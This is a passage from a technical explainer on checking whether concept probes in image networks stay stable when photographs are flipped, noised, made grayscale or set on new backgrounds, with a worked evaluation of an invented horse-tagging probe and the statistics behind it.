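A pooled probe is a simple way to avoid the failure in the clothing experiment. Suppose one channel responds to a horse's head, and its values along a row of four positions are 5, 0, 0, 0. After the horse moves right, they are 0, 0, 5, 0. A flattened probe with weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 gives 2.0 before the move and 0.5 after it. A pooled probe applies a single weight to the sum of the four values, so their order can't affect its score. The sum is 5 before and after the move.

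Pooling also reduces the number of training images needed. A flattened probe needs examples of heads in many places to learn suitable weights for each place, while a pooled probe learns one weight from all of them. The benefit was visible in the published flip test, where pooling raised R for all five methods.

Pooling discards location, so a pooled probe can't distinguish "cup left of plate" from "cup right of plate" unless individual channels already respond to the arrangement. Pooling also doesn't prevent the probe from relying on cues such as green, because summing a green channel over all positions still measures how much green the picture contains.

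### Why padding brings some location back

Pooling removes the location of an activation on the grid, but a channel's value can still depend on location, mainly because of padding. A convolutional filter combines each position with its neighbours, and at the border some neighbours are missing. Networks usually fill these gaps with zeros.

A row of five identical pixels with the value 1 shows the effect. A filter that adds each pixel to its two neighbours should give 3 everywhere, but with zeros beyond both ends it gives:

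2, 3, 3, 3, 2

The next layer can locate the edges by detecting the 2s, even though the row itself is uniform. Over many layers, this information spreads inwards, and a channel can end up responding mainly near the top of the frame or in one corner. Circular padding prevented this in the clothing network. It fills in the missing neighbour with the value from the opposite end of the row, which gives 3 at every position.

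*Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) identifies zero padding as a key source of a network's information about absolute position. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) shows that this information can survive averaging over all positions. With zero padding, a network identified an object's location from the averaged channels with 100% accuracy in all three versions of the task. The pattern of active channels encoded the location. Changing the order of the channels disrupted the location answers, but object recognition depended much less on the order.

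That network was trained to report locations, so the result shows that pooled channels can carry location information, but not how much an ordinary "horse" probe uses it. A researcher can check a particular layer by placing the same objects on the left and right of otherwise similar pictures and training a pooled probe to distinguish left from right. If this probe succeeds on new pictures, the pooled activations contain location information, and the "horse" probe could depend on it.

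The "building" probes that respond to the upper corners of the image may be an example. If they detected sky, they should respond to all of it, not just one corner. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore suspect that padding helps the network mark position.

Comparing flattened and pooled probes helps locate the cause. In a flattened probe, a bright corner can come from the weights, since the probe may give a channel extra weight there. A pooled probe gives each channel the same weight at every position, so a bright corner must come from the activations. The corner pattern was much weaker in the pooled probes but did not disappear, which suggests that the flattened probes' weights caused much of it and the network's activations caused the rest.

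The activations may reflect the sky rather than padding, because the corners of many building photographs show the clearest patch of sky. To test this, the researcher can crop the photograph so that the sky from the corner moves elsewhere in the frame or disappears. If the bright patch follows the sky, the probe responds to the content, but if it stays in the corner whatever the corner shows, position is the likelier cause.

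### Averaging over changed copies

Crabbé and van der Schaar also show how to make any concept probe stable without retraining it. For each image, the researcher runs the probe on every changed version and averages the results:

averaged score(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_T score(T(x))

G is the set of changes, including the one that leaves the image unchanged, and |G| is the number of changes in the set. Suppose a photograph scores 2.0 and its mirror image scores −0.6, for an average of 0.7. Starting from the mirror image gives the same average, because mirroring it gives back the original photograph.

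The general proof has the same form. If the changes form a symmetry group, applying one of them to the image before averaging only reorders the versions, which doesn't change their sum. Averaging over all shifts that move activations by whole grid positions and wrap around at the edges turns a flattened probe into a pooled one, because each activation is multiplied by every weight of its channel equally often and the result depends only on the channel's average weight.

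In the experiments with clothing and heartbeats, the probes became steadily more stable as the average included more shifts, and perfectly stable once it included all of them (100 for clothing and 187 for heartbeats). CARs improved faster than CAVs. The main practical drawback is that each shifted version needs its own pass through the network, although averaging over a random sample of shifts gives part of the improvement.

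The proof doesn't cover changes that can't be undone, such as grayscale conversion. Suppose a colour photograph scores 2.0 and its grayscale version scores 0.8, so the average is 1.4. Converting the grayscale version again changes nothing, so its average is 0.8. Averaging therefore reduces the fall from 1.2 to 0.6 but doesn't remove it. Noise has a similar problem, because adding noise to an already noisy picture makes it noisier.

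Averaging scores also hides disagreement between versions of an image. Averaging verdicts instead gives the share of versions in which the probe detects the concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend reading the result this way to avoid trusting it too much. A value of 0.5 for the photograph and its mirror image shows that the probe's two verdicts differ, while the averaged score of 0.7 looks like an ordinary "present". They prefer methods that are stable by design and see averaging as the next best option. They also say that enforcing stability makes sense only if the network itself is stable. Otherwise, the averaged probe can make the network appear unaffected by mirroring when it isn't.

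### Training on changed images

The researcher can also add altered copies of the training photographs, with the same labels, and train a new probe on the originals and copies together. A grayscale copy of a photograph of a horse in a pasture contains no green, so a probe that depends on green will misclassify some of the copies, and training will push it towards other features. Unlike averaging, this needs only one pass through the network for each new image.

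Training the probe on augmented copies doesn't guarantee that it will be stable on new photographs. Even counting the copies, a probe usually has far more weights than training images, so many directions will still fit every copy perfectly, and some of them will be unstable on other images.

Training for stability can also remove useful information. If colour helps to distinguish horses from cows, a probe that has learned to ignore it may become less accurate on colour photographs. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) reports a possible example of such a loss of accuracy in a system that learns to describe unlabeled images with written concepts. A classifier using those concepts was 83.46% accurate when the training signal came from the original images, and 80.77 to 82.69% accurate when it came from images with crops, colour changes or other alterations. The evidence is weak because the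 published accuracies all fit a test set of 260 images, which would make the difference only two to seven images. The experiment also tested a system that discovers concepts, rather than probes for known ones.

The larger problem is that such training makes the test less informative. Before it, stability under grayscale conversion is evidence that the probe doesn't depend on colour and so may be detecting the animal. Afterwards, the probe is stable because its training rewarded stability, and it could have become stable by relying on the texture of the grass instead of its colour. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore warn about testing a probe on the changes used to train it.

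Testing with changes left out of the training restores some of that value. The table shows invented standardised shifts for a probe before and after training on grayscale copies:

| Change used in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Hue shift | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| New background | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The grayscale result shows only that the training worked. The probe never trained on hue shifts, so that result is more informative, and it suggests that the probe now depends less on colour in general. The results with new backgrounds show that the probe still depends on the surroundings.

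The held-out augmentations need to differ enough from those used in training, because a probe trained with one kind of noise will probably be stable under a similar kind, whatever it detects. The researcher also has to avoid adjusting the training until the results on the held-out augmentations look good, because those augmentations would then influence the probe even though it never trained on them.

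A researcher with several changes to test can leave out each in turn. With flips, noise, grayscale and new backgrounds, they would train four probes, each on three of the changes, and test each probe on the fourth. The results show how well this kind of training carries over to an unfamiliar change. They don't directly test a final probe trained on all four, which would need a fifth change not used in its training.

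## Making the test part of a probe's evaluation

Suppose a picture archive wants to tag every photograph that shows a horse, and a researcher has trained a pooled probe on ResNet50 to do it. The archive and its numbers are invented to illustrate one evaluation from plan to verdict.

### Writing the plan before scoring any image

The researcher first writes down what counts as a horse, which changes to test and at what strength, how many photographs to use, and which results would count as a pass. Someone who chooses the noise level after seeing the scores can easily pick one at which the probe happens to pass.

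The plan lists four changes: a horizontal flip, Gaussian noise light enough that people can still recognize the image, grayscale, and a new background without pasture. Grayscale matters because the archive holds many black-and-white photographs. The plan also includes composites on a different background of the same kind as the original, to measure the effect of the editing itself.

Choosing the pass marks is harder. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that no standard method exists for assessing whether a CAV captures its concept, so there is no accepted threshold to borrow. The researcher can derive one from the gap between the mean scores with and without a horse. If the threshold lies halfway between the two means and the movements follow a bell curve around zero, each standardised shift corresponds to a chance of losing a photograph with the average horse score:

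| Standardised shift | Chance that an average horse photograph is lost |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 43 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 6 |

The researcher decides that 1 in 43 is tolerable. The other reference is a set of control probes: 20 probes trained on shuffled labels and one false-positive probe, which never saw a horse in training. The plan then sets four pass marks:

- accuracy of at least 80% on unchanged photographs
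- a standardised shift below 0.2 for each of the four changes, including the whole 95% interval
- fewer changed verdicts than any of the 20 shuffled-label probes, again for each change
- a background gap (accuracy on same-kind backgrounds minus accuracy on new ones) below 10 percentage points

These marks suit a tagging tool or a probe that monitors a stream of images. For the monitoring probe, the researcher should set separate limits for misses and false alarms, since one may do far more harm than the other.

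A probe used to explain a model needs different pass marks. If its CAV mixes horse and pasture, nobody can tell which of the two the explanation reflects, so the limit on the background gap should be stricter. The grayscale mark can be looser if retraining shows that the network itself stops representing the horse when colour is removed.

When a researcher uses a probe's direction to remove a bias, the direction's sensitivity to associated features can be welcome. The researcher should check that the direction responds to the cue and that removing the direction does not damage concepts the model still needs.

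### Splitting the photographs

The researcher has 400 photographs, half of them with a horse. For each half, 50 photographs are for training, 50 for choosing settings such as the layer and the noise level, and 100 for the final test. The training and test sets are the same size as those of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. The false-positive probe needs additional photographs without horses. If the first probe wrongly detects a horse in 14% of these, the researcher needs about 360 of them to find 50 false positives.

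Every version of a photograph must stay in the same part of the split. With so few training images, the probe classifies all of them correctly, and it will probably also classify their mirrored or noisy copies correctly. Such copies in the test set would make the probe look more accurate and more stable than it is. Near-duplicates, such as ten frames of one horse taken within a minute, cause the same problem, so the researcher keeps each series in one part.

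The backgrounds for the composites can also leak training data into the test. If a street scene was a "no horse" example in training, the probe has learned to give that exact scene a negative score. A test horse pasted onto it will then score lower for a reason unrelated to horses. The researcher therefore takes the backgrounds from photographs used nowhere else.

The written plan should state where the horse-free photographs come from, because Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues warn in *Concept activation vectors* (2025) that the CAV can depend strongly on this choice. A probe trained against photographs of kitchens may give quite different results from one trained against photographs of cow pastures, even if both are called horse probes.

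### Making the changed images once

Flipping and grayscale conversion each give one version of a photograph. Noise and backgrounds are chosen at random, so the researcher makes five noisy versions, five composites on backgrounds of the same kind and five on backgrounds of new kinds. With the original, that makes 18 versions of each photograph, or 3,600 images for the 200 test photographs.

The network has to process each image only once, because the horse probe, the 20 shuffled-label probes and the false-positive probe all use the same stored activations. Each probe then scores an image with one dot product. At the layer used here, the pooled activations are 2,048 numbers per image, or about 29 megabytes for all 3,600 images at four bytes per number. Flattened activations would take about 1.4 gigabytes. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) similarly saves computation by running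 all its concept models on pre-computed network outputs instead of raw images.

A "dog" probe at the same layer could reuse the flipped, noisy and grayscale versions, but it would need its own composites with dogs cut out. Most of the work in the evaluation is drawing masks and looking at composites.

Before computing any measure, the researcher should confirm that the changes reached the network. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) checked their own tests of language-model benchmarks, which also compare results before and after an edit. One formatting change never reached the scoring code, so all the "changed" questions on two benchmarks were identical to the originals, and the results looked stable. A check at a different point in the software had shown only 0.2% and 1.8% of the questions to be identical.

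The same mistake is easy to make with images. For instance, the program might load stored activations of the original photograph instead of the grayscale one. Checking that the activations differ between versions catches this. Li and colleagues introduced another bug while fixing the first, so the check needs repeating after every fix. They recommend publishing a log of such errors with the numbers before and after each fix.

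### Reading the report

The table gives the horse probe's results, with the controls in the last two columns. For the random changes, the researcher first averages over the five versions of each photograph, then over photographs. "Others" are the photographs without a horse.

| Change | Changed verdicts, horses | Changed verdicts, others | Changed verdicts, all | Standardised shift (95% interval) | Accuracy after the change | Shuffled-label probes, changed verdicts | False-positive probe, changed verdicts |
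|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 85% | – | – |
| Flip | 5% | 3% | 4% | 0.08 (0.07–0.09) | 84% | 5–11% | 5% |
| Noise | 4.0% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 0.09 (0.08–0.10) | 84% | 6–11% | 5% |
| Grayscale | 9% | 7% | 8% | 0.16 (0.13–0.19) | 82% | 10–18% | 10% |
| Background of the same kind | 14% | 10% | 12% | 0.21 (0.18–0.24) | 80% | 13–21% | 14% |
| New background | 36% | 14% | 25% | 0.38 (0.32–0.44) | 66% | 23–33% | 33% |

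Without augmentation, the probe correctly classifies 84 of the 100 horse photographs and 86 of the 100 others, an accuracy of 85%. Li and colleagues ask that a system beat a trivial baseline by two standard errors before anyone interprets its stability. With 200 photographs and a baseline of 50%, that requires 57% accuracy. The probe exceeds both this and the archive's own threshold of 80%. The false-positive probe reaches 76%.

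The probe passes both marks when images are flipped horizontally, so it doesn't depend strongly on left and right. But the false-positive probe is almost as stable, so passing is little evidence that the probe detects horses.

**Noise.** The same reading applies. Horses and other photographs change about equally often, so the noise does not push the probe towards either verdict.

The probe passes the grayscale test, but by a smaller margin. Of the nine horse photographs whose result changed, eight went from "present" to "absent" and one went the other way. Scores fell by an average of 0.35 for horse photographs and 0.05 for the other photographs, with a gap of 3.0 between the groups. The probe seems to make some use of colour. If the archive has many black-and-white pictures, it is worth spending an afternoon retraining the probe on grayscale photographs to see whether the network still has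 the information needed to detect horses.

Accuracy falls by 5 points when the horses are pasted onto backgrounds of the same kind (other pastures or stables). This drop is roughly the effect of the cutting and pasting itself, and it has no pass mark of its own.

With a new background, the probe detects 52 of 100 horses, down from 84. The standardised shift is nearly twice the limit, and the 25% change rate is within the range of the shuffled-label probes. The background gap is 80 − 66 = 14 points, above the limit of 10.

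The probe therefore fails, and the archive should not use it for horses outside their usual surroundings. However, its hard accuracy is 9 points higher than the false-positive probe's 57%, so the training photographs with horses did teach it something about horses beyond what the surroundings provide.

The researcher can now add training photographs of horses in streets and stables, or try another method. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend classifier probes when training images are plentiful, pattern probes when they are scarce, segmentation probes for objects with masks, and a combination when detection and location both matter. Either way, the improved probe needs new test photographs, because the old ones influenced how the researcher built it.

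### How certain the numbers are

Mirroring 100 horse photographs changed the probe's verdict on five of them. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for that rate is about 1.6% to 11.3%. Even if no verdict had changed, the data would still be compatible with a rate of 3.6%. Estimating a rate near 5% to within 2 percentage points takes about 450 photographs.

Grayscale changed nine horse verdicts and the flip changed five. To compare them, the researcher counts only the photographs whose verdict changed under one augmentation but not the other. If three photographs had their verdicts changed by both, six were changed only by grayscale and two only by the flip. Eight fair coin tosses split 6–2 or more unevenly 29% of the time, so the test does not show that grayscale changes verdicts more often than the flip does.

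Random draws need more care because results from the same photograph may not be independent. In the noise test, the probe's verdict changed on 20 of the 500 noisy horse images. Treating these as 500 independent results gives an interval of about 2.5% to 6.1%. But if all 20 came from four photographs on which the verdict changed in every draw, the result is better counted as four photographs in 100, and the interval is 1.1% to 9.9%.

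Resampling by photograph, a form of the bootstrap, avoids this error. The program draws 100 horse photographs and 100 others at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and keeps all 18 versions of each. It then recomputes every measure, including the gap between the two groups. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each measure form its interval. For the background gap of 14 points, the interval might be 9 to 19. The measured gap fails the plan's limit of 10, but the evidence that the true gap exceeds 10 is not conclusive because the interval extends below 10.

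Resampling each photograph together with its changed versions also avoids needlessly wide intervals. Li and colleagues describe the mistake of resampling originals and changed versions separately. In the horse test, the scores of the 200 photographs have a standard deviation of about 2.1, while the movements caused by the flip have one of about 0.3. The standard error of the average signed movement is 0.3 / √200 ≈ 0.02 if each photograph stays paired with its mirror image. Breaking the pairs raises it to √2 × 2.1 / √200 ≈ 0.21, ten times as large, which would hide a small but consistent drift.

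More draws per photograph help only up to a point. The new backgrounds changed 36% of horse verdicts. With one background per horse, the standard error is 4.8 points. If half of the variation comes from the backgrounds and half from differences between horses, five backgrounds per horse reduce it to 3.7 points, and an unlimited number would only reach 3.4. After five draws, it is better to spend the effort on more photographs. (If all composites share just a handful of backgrounds, those are a small sample too, and the program should resample them as well.)

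*Interpretable but Fragile?* estimates uncertainty by comparing two models on five random subsets of 200 pictures each and testing the five differences. It uses the same pictures for both models, which is good practice. But the subsets can overlap, and subsets that share many pictures give more similar results than independent samples would. Resampling the whole test set makes fuller use of the data.

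### One row per concept and change

The average standardised shift across the table's four changes is 0.18, which is within the limit of 0.2 even though the probe fails badly on new backgrounds. Averages over concepts or datasets can also hide failures.

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) added a hospital logo to retinal images and measured how much of a model's concept explanation stayed the same, where 1 means complete overlap. For one model and the concept "optic disc", the overlap was 0.98, 0.99, 0.91 and 0.45 on four datasets. The mean of 0.83 is fairly high but doesn't represent any of the four. The effect also depended on which harmless mark the researchers added. The same model's explanations for "vessel" had an overlap of 0.66 to 0.72 with a date added, but only 0.25 to 0.43 with the logo. Each dataset contributed just ten images, so the individual values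 are rough.

Reporting 148 concepts and four changes separately gives 592 results, and about 30 of their 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance. The worst result in such a list will therefore be partly due to chance. *Interpretable but Fragile?* uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. With 592 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 592, the next below 0.05 / 591, and so on. A simpler remedy is to test the suspicious concepts again on new photographs.

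### What each measure adds

The horse probe also has a segmentation score of 0.31. The horses cover 22% of the picture on average, so the chance level is 0.22. More than two thirds of the probe's evidence is outside the horse, which agrees with the poor result on new backgrounds.

That agreement is useful because the two measures have different weaknesses. The segmentation score uses unedited photographs, so editing flaws such as bad cuts and odd lighting cannot affect it, but it ignores the strength of the response. Hard accuracy shows how many errors come from relying on the background, but it also includes errors caused by the editing.

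A horse probe that really detects brown coats would get a high segmentation score and high hard accuracy, because the brown is on the horse and stays there when the background changes. A grayscale test or a hue shift would expose it. These tests need no labels or masks, and they show which property of the picture changes the score. They can't show that the probe detects anything, so ordinary accuracy is still needed to measure that.

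Nicolson and colleagues offer tools for other problems, including entanglement between the CAVs of different concepts. A "horse" probe that also responds to cows could pass all four measures if the test set contains few cows.

### From a pattern of results to its likely cause

The readings in this table are starting points for the next check. Most patterns have more than one possible cause.

| Pattern | Likely reading | Next check |
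|---|---|---|
| Stable under flips, noise and grayscale, but not on new backgrounds | The probe relies on the surroundings | Compare with backgrounds of the same kind |
| Equally unstable on new backgrounds and on backgrounds of the same kind | The probe reacts to the editing | Improve the masks, soften the edges |
| Stable everywhere, accuracy near 50% | The probe does not detect the concept, or always gives the same verdict | Compare with random directions |
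| Stable everywhere, good hard accuracy, but the score stays high after removing the object | The scene is enough to trigger the probe | Test on more empty scenes |
| Unstable only in grayscale | The probe uses a colour cue, or the network needs colour | Retrain on grayscale photographs |
| Unstable only under flips | A flattened probe weights positions differently | Train a pooled probe |
| Unstable under crops that keep the whole object | The score depends on the object's size | Average the concept map over the object |
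| Many changed verdicts, small standardised shift | Many photographs score near the threshold | Look at the spread of the scores |
| Few changed verdicts, but nearly all scores fall | The verdicts hide a drift | Test at a higher strength |
| No movement at all | The change never reached the network | Compare the activations |

### Toolkits and ready-made test sets

No widely known toolkit from 2025 or 2026 appears to test concept probes with image changes that preserve the concept, although a lesser-known one may exist. Researchers have to assemble the test from parts.

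The closest match is ConceptSMILE, the framework behind the retina example. It combines five checks, including stability when someone adds a date or logo, agreement between repeated runs, and whether a concept's response changes when the relevant region is blacked out. Mollapour and colleagues applied it to a segmentation model and a vision-language model, but it would also work with a linear probe because it only requires a system that gives each concept a score. It is slower than the evaluation described here because it makes 50 partly masked versions of every picture and fits an extra model to the responses. The full study used 40 pictures and three concepts. The researchers could not include Google's Gemini, apparently because so many altered pictures triggered Google's usage restrictions.

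Captum, a general-purpose library for interpreting neural networks, comes close to providing this test for images. Its version 0.4 includes Attack Comparator, a tool that measures how any input change, including standard image transformations, affects a model (Meta AI, 2021). A researcher could wrap the network and the probe together as one model and pass that to the tool, but would still have to supply the control probes and choose the input changes.

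Concept libraries mostly focus on building concept vectors and models. DetoxAI computes CAVs by four methods, including a classifier and a difference of means, and PyC's *pytorch concepts* helps build concept-based models. Interpreto works on language models, and Poche, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) present it as a complete pipeline from activations to concepts.

Existing benchmarks can supply test images, once people have confirmed that the concept is still visible in them. *GramLoop* (2026), a study of robust image segmentation and object detection, uses two large photograph collections whose images have been damaged in 15 ways, at five strengths each. One collection, ADE20K, has pixel-level labels, so a researcher could also compute segmentation scores on it. *ContextShift* turns 4,952 photographs into 131,885 test images for object detectors by changing the context around the objects.

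Two other projects evaluate concepts without testing this kind of stability. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes measures of whether the concepts in an explanation are present in the picture and in the right place. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) generates labeled datasets for concept bottleneck models and lets the researcher control the concepts and the quality of the labels. A similar generator could also help with probes by producing the same scene with and without a horse, so the researcher wouldn't have to cut and paste one in.
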